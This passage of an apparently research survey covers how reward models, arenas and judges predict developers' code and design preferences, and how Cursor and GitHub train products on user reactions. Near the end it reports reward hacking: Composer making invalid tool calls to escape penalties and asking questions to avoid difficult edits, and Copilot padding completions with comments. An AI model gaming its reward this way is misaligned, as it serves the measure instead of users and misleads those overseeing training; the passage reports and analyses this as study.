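Some judgements about design have right answers, and models struggle with those too. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AUV-Bench*, had professional designers rate web pages on eight criteria, such as colour, typography and layout, and found that the scores of 12 newer models agreed moderately with the designers' averages. They also created 660 test cases by damaging pages in controlled ways, for instance by breaking the spacing. A model had to pick out the damaged version, name the kinds of flaw and mark where they were. The best model did all three correctly in only 24.7% of cases. The flaws broke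 shared principles that senior designers had helped to write down, so knowing an individual's taste would not have prevented these failures.

In Peng and colleagues' data, raters agreed 72% of the time about forms, but only 54–57% of the time about login screens, camera and media player interfaces, and pages of terms and conditions. Forms have a clear purpose and a fairly standard structure, which leaves less room for preference. An agent could reasonably rely on pooled preferences when designing a form, but offer the user a choice when designing a media player.

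To find out why people disagreed, the researchers chose the 106 pairs that had split the raters 10–10 or 11–9. Thirteen of the raters wrote a reason for each choice. They mostly mentioned the same criteria, such as layout, readability, colour and how easy it was to find the main button, but they had different preferences. Some preferred a calm screen with few options, while others thought sparse screens lacked features. On a screen selling an upgrade, half of the raters chose a light theme and half a dark one. For a Bible app, they were split between decorative pictures and a plainer layout. Raters also weighted the same considerations differently, so two who both liked pictures might disagree because one cared more about readability and the other about polish.

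### Personal and pooled predictions

If these differences are stable, personal models should predict people's choices better than a pooled one, as they did in *DesignPref*. Peng and colleagues' personal models, each trained on 360 comparisons, were right 60.16% of the time on average, compared with 57.45% for the pooled model trained on all 7,200. A pooled model trained on 360 comparisons was right 56.73% of the time.

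That advantage is small and depended on how the models were trained. When the personal models learned only which screen won, not whether it was "better" or "much better", their accuracy fell to 57.24%. The pooled model was also better at predicting the exact answer on the four-point scale, at 41.23% against 34.37% for the personal models. GPT-5, given no examples, picked the preferred screen 57.70% of the time.

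The later study further weakens the case for personal models. Its system predicts a person's choice from what earlier users chose on similar-looking pairs. Even when it weighted those users equally, and so used no information about the person, it was slightly more accurate (61.12%) than the personal models with 360 comparisons each. The tests were not identical, but using pooled data better seems to have helped at least as much as hundreds of personal judgements.

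Pooled models could still improve a good deal without learning anything about individuals. Weak preferences matched the majority's choice 66.9% of the time and strong ones 77.7%. A model that always chose the majority's favourite would therefore be right just under 70% of the time, after weighting by how often people expressed each kind of preference. The true figure is a little lower because each person's own vote helps to form the majority. Pooled models could still cover most of the distance from 61% to 70%. Only a personal model could go beyond that, and only if people choose consistently.

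Nobody knows how many comparisons a personal model needs. *DesignPref* always used 360 for training and did not test smaller numbers. The later study tested at most eight, which added less than one percentage point. People's willingness to answer also limits the number. Eight comparisons take two or three minutes, whereas the full set of 600 took each rater hours.

### Taste, indifference or carelessness

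Low agreement doesn't prove that people have different tastes, because careless raters would also disagree. Suppose that, for every pair of screens, three-quarters of people choose one and a quarter choose the other. Two people will then agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), almost exactly as often as in Peng and colleagues' data. This split could arise because a quarter of people prefer the less popular screen, or because everyone prefers the same screen but picks the wrong one a quarter of the time. Asking everyone again, without reminding them of their first answers, would distinguish these cases. People with firm tastes would repeat their choices, while careless raters would repeat theirs only 62.5% of the time.

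There is some reason to doubt how carefully the raters judged. The experts in Mokhova and colleagues' study rated about 90 pairs an hour, which leaves about 40 seconds to read a problem and two programs. The researchers describe checks for mechanical answering, such as switching regularly between left and right, but only for the stage when they collected written reasons. In the interface study, raters spent 15 to 24 seconds on each pair according to the later paper, and about nine according to the earlier one.

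Indifference probably also explains part of the disagreement. The raters had no way to say they had no preference, and three-quarters of their judgements about screens were weak preferences. These matched the majority less often than the strong ones did.

However, Peng and colleagues found that each person's reasons were fairly consistent. They repeatedly split the screens into two halves and scored how much each person emphasised certain considerations in each half. The typical correlation between the halves was 0.92 for readability versus polish, 0.84 for simplicity versus completeness, and 0.53 for colour theme. This consistency is some evidence of taste, though a person could also have a habit of writing "clean" whichever screen they chose.

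Raters kept 92.7% of their choices when they wrote their reasons and had a chance to change their minds. These pairs had divided the group almost equally, so that consistency would be impressive if the raters' earlier answers had not been on the screen. Peng and colleagues also mention that some people switched on repeated or similar pairs, but give no rate.

The evidence of carelessness is stronger for code. In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a particular developer would call a piece of Java code readable, neutral or unreadable. They gave GPT-4o three of the developer's earlier ratings as examples, and it did slightly worse than an older model trained on the most common ratings. To find out why, they sampled 384 pairs of ratings from each of two datasets, with each pair from the same person. They looked for any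 difference in the code that could explain the ratings, however odd the preference it implied. They found none in 32% of the pairs from one dataset and 23% from the other.

These percentages may overstate the problem, because nobody rated the same code twice and the researchers called ratings inconsistent when they could not think of a reason for the difference. In their published example, a developer rated one fragment neutral and a similar but not identical one readable, which is one step higher. Three examples are also very few to learn a person's taste from. But if even half of these contradictions are real, a personal model trained on such ratings would learn a lot of noise. A pooled model is less affected, because averaging removes most of the noise.

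In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people to grade 40 Java assignments by beginners for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation. They secretly included one assignment twice to test each grader's consistency. Of the 22 graders who did not notice, only one gave it the same four grades both times. Agreement between graders was also very low, with an average alpha below 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation.

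Alpha for correctness was only 0.2, although whether a program works is hardly a matter of taste. This result is the best reason not to treat low agreement about code as evidence of personal preference. But the test repeated only one assignment, and matching four grades exactly is harder than choosing the same program from a pair twice. It still shows that people with a shared marking guide can disagree with one another, and with themselves, about fairly objective questions.

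Psychologists who study faces and art separate taste from noise by having people rate the same things twice, then comparing each person's consistency with the agreement between people. As *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains, a person's own consistency is an upper limit on how far people can be expected to agree with each other. If agreement between people comes close to that limit, nearly all of the stable judgement is shared, but if it falls far short, much of that judgement is private taste. The table gives average correlations from that study and from *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*.

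| What people rated | Between two people | Same person, second time |
|---|---|---|
| How much they liked abstract art | 0.19–0.21 | 0.71 |
| Attractiveness of faces | 0.48–0.58 | 0.80 |
| Dominance of unfamiliar faces | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Gender of unfamiliar faces | 0.79 | 0.87 |

People agreed very little about abstract art, but they were fairly consistent in what they liked, and the researchers attribute about 75% of taste in abstract art to the individual. Low agreement about interfaces is therefore compatible with strong personal taste. We won't know whether interface design resembles abstract art in this way until someone repeats the 600 comparisons without showing people their earlier answers. For code, the results from Messer and colleagues' graders suggest that people might be inconsistent in their own judgements too, in which case there would be less personal taste to learn than the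 disagreement between them implies.

The format of the question may also lower agreement, since someone choosing between two bad screens may have no good reason to pick either. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) asked 21 professional designers to comment on generated screens, sketch on them or edit them directly, as they would at work. The researchers turned this feedback into pairs of screens, one an improved version of the other. People agreed more about these pairs than about ordinary choices between two generated screens. Part of the reason must be that a screen and its corrected version are easier to tell apart. But that is an advantage for training an agent, and it supports Awais's view that edits are worth collecting.

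### Preferences outside a project

Rating studies measure what people prefer when both options are equally easy to have, so even perfectly consistent ratings can't show which preferences matter at work or would save a developer time. An expert who strongly prefers sparse comments might not spend ten seconds deleting the extra ones from an agent's code. Function size might affect an expert's work for years, even if they marked only a slight preference for small functions.

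The programs in Mokhova and colleagues' pairs are also mostly standard exercises, such as sorting a list, which nobody has to maintain. According to Goedecke, toy problems like these can't reveal an engineer's taste, because there are no real circumstances for the engineer's values to fit. The researchers chose pairs that differ sharply on one axis, which makes the results easier to interpret, but the options a coding agent chooses between in real work usually differ in several ways at once, and often only slightly. The researchers acknowledge that success on their test would not guarantee a competent coding agent.

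Much of the disagreement might disappear in a real project, because the project's conventions settle many of the questions on which the experts differed. Two studies of AI-generated Java code by a team at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, seem to show this. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), developers from many companies rated how readable the code was, and alpha was only 0.14, or 0.16 among the most advanced developers. For *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues then asked ten JetBrains developers who had worked on a shared codebase to rate 30 of these programs. Agreement was 0.78, which the researchers attribute partly to the developers' common background.

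However, the two numbers are not comparable. The second is an intraclass correlation, and Sergeyuk and colleagues don't say which version they used. Some versions measure how well two individuals agree, while others measure the reliability of the group's average, which can be high even when individuals disagree a lot. In the study of abstract art, for example, the reliability of the average was 0.92, although the correlation between two people was only about 0.2. If 0.78 is the reliability of an average over ten developers, the agreement between two of them is about 0.26, and sharing a codebase may have made little difference.

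A better test would place the same pair of programs in two real projects with different conventions, ask the same developers to choose between them in each project, and repeat the questions some weeks later. Choices that changed with the project would reflect convention, while differences between developers that persisted across both projects and over time would be personal taste.

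## Tests of models that predict which code or design people prefer

Rating studies collect a few hundred judgements from each person, but training an agent can use far more than any panel could supply. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to build websites. The model built about 3,000 sites in each of 35 rounds, roughly 107,500 in total. People comparing similar sites in an online arena spent nearly four minutes on each pair. At that rate, human judges would have needed about 3,400 hours to look at every site once, and training would have had to pause after each round until they finished.

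Researchers therefore use a reward model or an automatic judge in place of people. The obvious test of such a predictor is how often it picks the same output as a person.

### How arenas collect votes

An arena shows a user two outputs from unnamed models and records which one the user chooses. The least intrusive kind works inside a code editor. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free extension that suggests how to continue the code a developer is writing. It shows two completions, one above the other. The developer presses tab to insert the upper one or shift+tab to insert the lower one, and keeps typing if they like neither. Each insertion counts as a vote. In three months the extension served over 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, who typically took about seven seconds to choose.

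The extension shows the completions in random order and waits until both are ready, so neither position nor speed favours a model. But it records a vote only when a developer thinks at least one suggestion is worth inserting. A developer can notice a naming style in seven seconds, but often needs longer to find a subtle bug.

The votes ranked ten models very differently from automated tests. Their ranking had a correlation of at most 0.10 with each of three test-based benchmarks, compared with 0.62 with the ranking from votes on coding questions in a chat arena. These correlations are imprecise because there were so few models. The kind of task affected the results more than the programming language did. Switching from algorithm problems to website and server code substantially changed 31.1% of the head-to-head results, while switching from Python to other languages changed 6.7%. A predictor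 trained on votes about algorithms might therefore do badly on websites.

A similar extension collects votes on edits. The developer highlights some code, types an instruction and chooses between two models' versions. In *EDIT-Bench*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,672 accepted edits from 458 users this way. Ranking every new model by votes takes a lot of people, so they turned some of the requests into a benchmark with automated tests. They removed requests they considered trivial or stylistic, such as adding a comment, which left 109 distinct problems. Although one of the remaining instructions, "do not use R style, use python style", concerns a convention, a model's score on the benchmark is a poor measure of taste. The original votes may still reflect a good deal of it.

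LMArena's *WebDev Arena* describes the best-known source of votes on whole websites, an arena that opened in December 2024. A user types a request such as "Build a simple chess game", two models each build a site, and the user tries both and votes. Users called both sites bad in 18% of votes, often because the code failed to run. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that the arena shows voters applications even when they are faulty, so some of the other votes must also reflect which site worked. Many votes came from sample prompts on the front page. When LMArena removed the duplicates, the number of votes fell from 103,096 to 61,473, but the ranking hardly changed.

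The arena also always instructed models to use TypeScript, one particular styling system and a single file, so votes could not show which languages, styling systems or folder structures developers prefer. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* introduced a successor, Code Arena, in which agents build whole applications over many steps. People in both arenas vote after using a running site, so their votes provide a lot of information about design and behaviour but little about details of the code such as variable names.

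### Thirteen judges and three kinds of vote

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 predictors on about 500 votes for each of three tasks: completing code, editing code, and answering coding questions in a chat arena. Seven predictors were general language models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, four were language models trained to judge, and two were reward models. For completions, the researchers kept only votes for the second option, because a hurried developer may accept the first without reading the other.

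Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. The first accuracy measure excludes pairs on which the judge changed its answer and counts how often it agreed with the developer on the rest. The second includes all pairs and appears, from the published figures, to count a changed answer as wrong. A judge that chose at random each time would score 50% on the first measure and 25% on the second.

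| Kind of vote | Best judge, consistent answers only | Best judge, all pairs | Majority of human annotators, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 68.1% | 60.8% | 83.3% |
| Edits | 56.1% | 47.0% | 66.7% |
| Chat answers | 67.4% | 57.6% | 70.0% |

Mittal and colleagues summarise the results as 6 to 18 points above chance, using the first measure. Even on that measure, the evidence for edits is weak. The best judge on edits, Skywork Critic, gave a consistent answer on only about 285 pairs, so the standard error is about 3 points. If 13 judges guessed at random, the best would do as well roughly one time in five. All 11 language models scored slightly above 50% on edits, so they probably detected some signal, but not much.

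The second measure penalises judges that change their answers when the order of the outputs is swapped. Atla Selene 1 Mini, one of the specially trained judges, scored 63.8% on chat answers by the first measure but only 19.0% by the second, which implies that it changed its answer on about 70% of the pairs. Reward models score each output separately, so the order can't affect them. This is how a reward model with 47.0% accuracy, which is below chance, ranked first for edits. A company can avoid the problem by asking a judge twice, once in each order, and ignoring the pairs on which its answer changes, but it then pays double and learns nothing from those pairs.

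Models that did well on standard tests did worse on these votes. Skywork Critic scores 93.3% on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, but between 56% and 63% on consistent answers about these three kinds of vote.

The human figures look much better, but they come from only 30 pairs of each kind. The majority of annotators agreed with the developer on 25 pairs of completions, 20 of edits and 21 of chat answers. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 66% to 93% for completions, 49% to 81% for edits and 52% to 83% for chat answers. The best judge's accuracy on consistent answers falls inside all three intervals. The paper compares the annotators with the judges' scores on a stricter measure, which penalises judges for changing their answers. When only consistent answers are counted, the annotators' lead shrinks to about 15, 11 and 3 points.

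### What the judges overvalue

Accuracy alone doesn't show what a judge gets wrong, so Mittal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe how paired outputs differed. They also had three engineers explain their own choices on 30 examples of each kind of vote. A language model merged these descriptions into ten criteria for each kind, such as conciseness or error handling. GPT-5.1 then scored every pair on every criterion, giving 1 if the second output met it better, −1 if the first did and 0 if they were equal.

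The researchers used these scores, s₁ to s₁₀, to predict choices with logistic regression, in which each criterion has a weight β:

log-odds of choosing the second output = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀

The researchers fitted one set of weights to the developers' choices and another to each judge's. The difference between the two weights for a criterion shows how much more or less it mattered to the judge than to the developers. For completions, GPT-5's weight on explicit, clear code was 0.50 lower than the developers'. If developers chose the clearer of two otherwise equal completions 60% of the time, a judge with this difference would choose it 48% of the time.

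The judges as a group differed significantly from developers on eight of the criteria. In chat, judges favoured longer explanations of the code, while developers preferred shorter ones and cared more about details specific to their problem. For completions, judges gave more weight than developers to the program's logic and less to its clarity. In one example, the program had to count, for each day, the consecutive previous days with a share price no higher than that day's. One completion set the first day's answer explicitly, while the other left it to the loop. The developer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judges that gave consistent answers chose the other.

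The judge may sometimes be right when it differs from the developers. Because it gives more weight to logic than a developer who decides in seven seconds, it may have detected a bug the developer missed. A company that adjusted the judge to match the votes might remove a useful check. But developers seem the better authority on explanations, since they have to read them.

The analysis also depends on GPT-5.1's scores. These were similar when the researchers repeated the scoring (a correlation of 0.91), but this doesn't rule out errors that GPT-5.1 makes consistently. The individual weights are fairly uncertain because there were only 500 votes of each kind.

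### How much accuracy disagreement allows

Because people disagree with one another, no judge can agree with all of them, so a judge's accuracy should be compared with what is attainable rather than with 100%. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), two experts judged 100 pairs of websites on which WebDev Arena users had already voted. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original voter 77.4% of the time and with each other 91.3% of the time. With ties included, these figures fell to 53.0% and 65.0%.

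Suppose that experts and voters are samples of the same population, and that a share m of people prefer the more popular site in a pair. A perfect pooled predictor always picks the more popular site, so it is right with probability m. Two people agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². If m is the same for every pair, 77.4% agreement implies that m is about 87%, so a pooled predictor could be at most 87% accurate. If people instead agree unanimously on 55% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, two people still agree about 77% of the time, but the highest possible accuracy is also about 77%. The true limit should lie between these two figures.

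By this estimate, a judge that matches 70% of votes on websites is already more than halfway from chance to the limit. The estimate is rough because experts differ from ordinary voters and 100 pairs is a small sample.

Changing the question annotators answer can raise the limit. Li and colleagues gave annotators a checklist of yes-or-no tests for each request, covering what the user intended, how the page looked and how it behaved. Agreement between annotators, with ties included, rose from 65.0% to 92.0%. The checklist presumably made them more careful, but they were also judging which site fulfilled more of the request instead of which one they liked. These labels are useful for measuring shared quality, but they leave out most personal taste.

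Against labels made with these checklists, the best model tested, GPT-4.1, was right 70.3% of the time, and human judges were right 84.6% of the time. Guessing would have scored well below 50%, since a tie was one of the possible answers. GPT-4.1 relied heavily on code. Its accuracy fell by about 10 points when the researchers withheld the code and showed only a screenshot, but by less than one point when they withheld the screenshot. This reliance on code is odd because the people whose choices it was predicting voted after using the sites.

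### Letting the judge use the site

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* tests whether a predictor improves when it can see how a site behaves. Chi and colleagues took 6,858 votes from Code Arena in July 2026. They excluded ties and sites that failed to build, and kept only votes from people who spent one to ten minutes with the sites. These filters probably raise the accuracy a predictor can reach, because they remove careless votes and some close calls. An agent then opened each site and took up to 30 actions, such as clicking a button or typing in a box. The predictor received a recording of the session along with the code.

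With the code alone, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the voter 65.6% of the time. Adding a screenshot of the first page raised this to 67.6%, and adding the recording raised it to 69.1%. The recordings did not improve GPT 5.6 Luna's agreement with voters. Chi and colleagues also trained a reward model on 20,160 earlier votes, which did slightly better than the Gemini judge. In one place, the paper reports that recordings raised the reward model's score from 68.2% to 70.2%. Elsewhere, it gives 69.7% for code alone and 70.8% for the best version.

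The gains were largest for simulations and games, which suggests that the recordings helped mainly by showing what did not work. In a separate experiment on games, a reward model that saw no code was right 64.4% of the time from the first frame of a recording, 67.8% from the first four frames, and 69.3% from all 26. Four frames cover little more than half a second, which would be long enough to notice that a game had failed to start but hardly long enough to judge whether it was fun.

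Larger models helped only a little. Tripling the reward model's size, from 9 billion to 27 billion parameters, added just over one point for games. The models may have been nearing the limit, or 8,640 training votes may have been too few for the larger model's size to make much difference.

The method helped more when the question had a right answer. Chi and colleagues collected games that users had complained about and turned each complaint into a requirement that nearly everyone would want met, whatever their taste, such as the player being able to stand on a platform. GPT 5.6 Sol recognised 71.1% of the broken requirements after playing the games and 63.0% after only reading the code. Within five attempts, agents fixed 75.5% of the broken requirements when they checked their repairs by playing, compared with 55.4% when they checked by reading.

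### Labels that nobody voted for

Much research on "human preferences" in code collects no choices from people. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) built training pairs for six preferences from solutions to programming exercises. They used software to label every pair. For efficiency, they counted the processor instructions each program used, and for conciseness they preferred the shorter program. They used Pylint, a tool that checks Python for common faults, to identify the cleaner code. For security, they inserted vulnerabilities into sound programs and labelled the originals as preferred.

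Small models learned these preferences easily. Training Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on the preferred examples raised the share of its correct programs that were simpler than a reference solution from 30.0% to 96.2%. A model can evidently learn a coding habit when the labels are consistent, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach it a team's conventions. But the experiment cannot show that developers wanted these habits. For example, a shorter program may name a variable `uc` instead of `user_count`, but the longer name is better by Mittal and colleagues' clarity criterion.

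Other labels come from language models. CodeUltraFeedback, a 2024 dataset, used one to judge coding preferences. An agent trained on such labels learns to produce what the judge rates highly, which can differ from what developers want, as the chat explanations showed. Wu and colleagues trained their reward model for interface design on both designers' judgements and pairs labelled by an existing scoring model. Whether the right answers came from people, tools or another model matters a good deal when interpreting any reported accuracy.

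### From a predictor to an agent

Two predictors with the same accuracy can have different effects on an agent trained with them. Suppose each matches people's votes 70% of the time, but one makes its mistakes at random and the other always picks the longer program, which people happened to choose in 70% of these votes. An agent trained on the first should improve, because random errors average out, while an agent trained on the second will write longer and longer programs, including many that nobody would have voted for.

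For the same reason, even the best judge's 56% on edits might be enough to train an agent if the judge's errors were random. But the analysis of criteria suggests that judges' errors follow patterns.

Researchers who train models on visual preferences seldom rely on a single predictor. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an image reward model trained on about 5 million arena votes. The researchers still added separate scores for whether an image included what the user asked for and whether it left out things they hadn't asked for, and a penalty for known kinds of reward hacking.

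Training on a design reward can also improve qualities other than beauty. *GDB-Reward* (2026) used a mixture of graphic design measures to train a model that writes prompts for an image generator. The resulting designs had more legible text and matched the specified colours more closely, but did not consistently look better. In *WebGen-R1* (2026), a reward for websites correlated at 0.76 with three developers' ratings of 101 sites. Part of that correlation may come from separating working sites from broken ones, which is easier than choosing between two good designs.

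Chi and colleagues compared two reward models by using each to train a copy of Qwen3.5-9B to build websites. One reward model was given only the code, and the other only recordings of the site in use. The two types were about equally accurate at predicting votes, at 69.7% with code and 69.0% with recordings. To save money during training, the researchers recorded a simple program clicking on the sites at random instead of an agent using them. Accuracy with such recordings was closer to 68%, so the copy trained with the recording-based reward model learned from a predictor that was, if anything, slightly less accurate.

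The copy whose reward model never saw the code nevertheless produced sites that failed to build less often, 11.5% of the time compared with 18.7% for the copy trained on the code-only reward. The paper says in one place that it wrote 35.7% less code, and in another that its code length grew 35.7% less. Both copies received the same penalties for failed builds, so those penalties cannot explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that reward models that read code tend to score long programs higher, and an agent cannot raise its score through length alone if the reward model never sees the code.

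This is good evidence that predictors with similar accuracy can produce different agents, although it comes from a single training run for each. It is weaker evidence about taste, because most people would consider shorter code and fewer failed builds improvements, and the paper describes the general quality of the two copies' sites as comparable. Among sites that worked, the copy trained on recordings gained 6.7 points in win rate over the original model, but an automatic judge calibrated to the same arena's data picked the winners. Nobody asked people to compare the two trained copies, so we don't know whether they would prefer the one with shorter code and fewer failed builds.

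## Products trained on their users' reactions

Researchers build reward models to stand in for people, who can't look at everything a model produces during training. A company with a popular coding tool has less need for this substitute, because its users look at the tool's output all day and react to it. Two companies have described how they use those reactions: Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, and Microsoft's GitHub, which makes the assistant Copilot. Their accounts, published on their own blogs, explain the methods in some detail but mostly omit sample sizes and starting values. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, which announced the completed purchase in August (Cursor, 2026). In November, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product was now called Grok Build.

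### When to make a suggestion

Cursor's autocomplete, Tab, predicts a developer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the edit as a suggestion, which the developer can accept by pressing tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025. This gave Cursor plenty of data on which suggestions people wanted.

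Bad suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the code on the screen isn't enough to predict what the developer will do next, so the tool has to determine when to show nothing. Copilot used to do this with a separate filter. Parth Thakkar, who examined it in 2022, found that it calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead changed the model itself, using reinforcement learning.

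Jackson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple set of rewards: 0.75 for a suggestion the developer accepts, −0.25 for one the developer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the developer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 0.25. Since showing nothing earns 0, a model that maximises its reward will make a suggestion when p is above 0.25 and otherwise show nothing. The same method works for any threshold t, because rewards of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection give an expected reward of p − t.

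These simple rewards would also favour trivial suggestions. A closing bracket that developers accept 90% of the time gets an average reward of 0.65, while a useful ten-line function that they accept 40% of the time gets 0.15. If the model could offer either, it would learn to offer the bracket. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion, presumably for this reason.

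The training method, policy gradient, also requires fresh data, because its adjustments raise the reward on average only if the suggestions came from the model that Cursor is adjusting. Suppose the old model offered a function one time in ten and a bracket the rest of the time, while the updated model offers each half the time. The old log contains functions only a fifth as often as the updated model offers them, so reactions to functions would have too little influence on the next adjustment. The log also contains no reactions to suggestions that the old model never made. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can train the next one. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

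The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Assuming developers were equally active, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all the improvement came from having fewer suggestions to dismiss. For example, if developers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and rejections would have fallen from 70 to 49. Cursor had used only developers' reactions to train its model to make fewer unwanted suggestions, but these figures don't show whether the suggested code itself got better.

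### Training an agent every five hours

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its own model for agent work. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated projects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent, and that a simulated user would introduce errors. They therefore also train Composer on sessions with real users.

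Each cycle starts with the version of Composer that people are using. The editor records their responses, and Cursor turns billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from these sessions into rewards, which it uses to adjust all the model's weights. The new version may be worse in ways the rewards did not capture, so Cursor runs tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If performance has not declined significantly, Cursor releases it and uses data from its users for the next cycle.

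The process takes about five hours, so the data are still fresh or nearly fresh. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh data are noisy, so each adjustment needs a large batch.

They report an A/B test, in which different users get different versions of a product at the same time. With the newly trained version of Composer 1.5, edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which might itself have made users slightly more satisfied. In Baumann and colleagues' logs, roughly 60% of agents' code reached a commit. If Composer's users previously kept the same share of edits, and the 2.28% is a relative increase, they would now keep about 61.4%.

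### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer also learned two ways of protecting its reward that did not help users. An agent reads a file or runs a command by making a tool call, which is text in a format the harness can carry out. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward.

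A discarded example earns neither a reward nor a penalty, so training did not directly encourage the broken calls. Presumably, penalties made other responses to hard tasks less likely, which made the broken calls more likely. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

In the second, subtler case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question. The incentive is the same as in Tab's formula. If a good edit scored 1, a bad edit scored −1 and Composer had a 30% chance of getting the edit right, editing would have an expected reward of −0.4 and asking would have a reward of 0. Tab had learned from a zero-reward option to hold back when it had nothing useful to offer, but Composer learned to avoid difficult work. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have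 fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, and the agents in Baumann and colleagues' logs rarely asked anything. But a reward based on edits can't show how many questions an agent should ask, and people probably differ in how many they will put up with.

### Correcting a single step

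A reward for a whole session is also a poor way to teach style. When an agent makes hundreds of tool calls, one badly named function hardly affects the final score, and the score doesn't show which step was at fault. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a more precise method. Cursor picks a message in which the model could have done better, writes a short hint and inserts it into the session at that point. In one example, Composer tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, and the hint lists the available tools.

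With the hint in its context, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and the valid alternatives a higher one. Training then shifts the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint, for that message only. The aim is for the model to behave as if it had received the hint. Cursor used this method for coding style and communication as well as tool errors.

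Hints are a more promising way to teach taste than a single score because they can specify what was wrong with a piece of code. Like Anthropic's design skill, they rely on the model being able to do better when told. But Cursor decides what to correct. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article about Composer 2.5, mentions that training also rewarded brevity and elegance, standards the company chose. A user's complaint, such as "we already have a helper for this", could serve as a hint with little rewriting, but Cursor's post does not describe using complaints this way.

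### How Copilot's measures changed

GitHub Copilot's completions continue the code a developer is typing. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company built the original Copilot to get the highest possible acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

Short suggestions are easier to check and less likely to contain a mistake, so developers may accept them more often. But a higher acceptance rate can leave less code in the file. For example, a ten-character Copilot completion that developers accept 60% of the time would leave an average of 6 characters, while a 200-character function that they accept 30% of the time and then cut by half would leave 30. GitHub therefore also began to optimise for accepted-and-retained characters, a measure of how much suggested code stays in the file.

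That measure has the opposite bias, because a wordy solution scores higher than a terse one that does the same job. Filler counts in full unless someone deletes it. An early version of GitHub's new model wrote overlong completions padded with comments, which GitHub calls reward hacking.

GitHub doesn't blame the retained-character measure for the padding. It says its training rewards covered quality, relevance and helpfulness, and it used measures of users' behaviour to compare finished models. But something in the training reward must have favoured length, and comments are a safe way to add length because they can't stop a program from running. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary comments, which gave all users the same default for commenting, the issue on which the experts in Mokhova and colleagues' study disagreed most.

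Copilot's users therefore influenced the model mainly by helping GitHub choose between candidates. GitHub first runs automated tests and has a language model score the completions. Its own developers and partners then try the candidates and comment on their readability, trustworthiness and "taste". Finally, GitHub releases a model only if it does significantly better in an A/B test. The new completion model raised the number of retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. It also responded 35% faster, which may explain part of the gain, since a suggestion is more useful if it appears before the developer has typed the next few words.

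GitHub used similar tests for next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that resembles Tab. It first trained the feature's model on pull requests, but the model tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing. Pull requests show the final code but not the abandoned attempts or the order of the edits, and they contain almost no examples of when it was right to leave the code alone. Training on recordings of volunteers editing code inside the company worked much better. This supports Awais's view that the editing process contains information that finished code does not.

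GitHub later added reinforcement learning, with a large language model grading suggestions against criteria that GitHub regularly revises. The table compares each release with the one it replaced. The last column multiplies the first two changes, assuming the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by developers | Total accepted, calculated |
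|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

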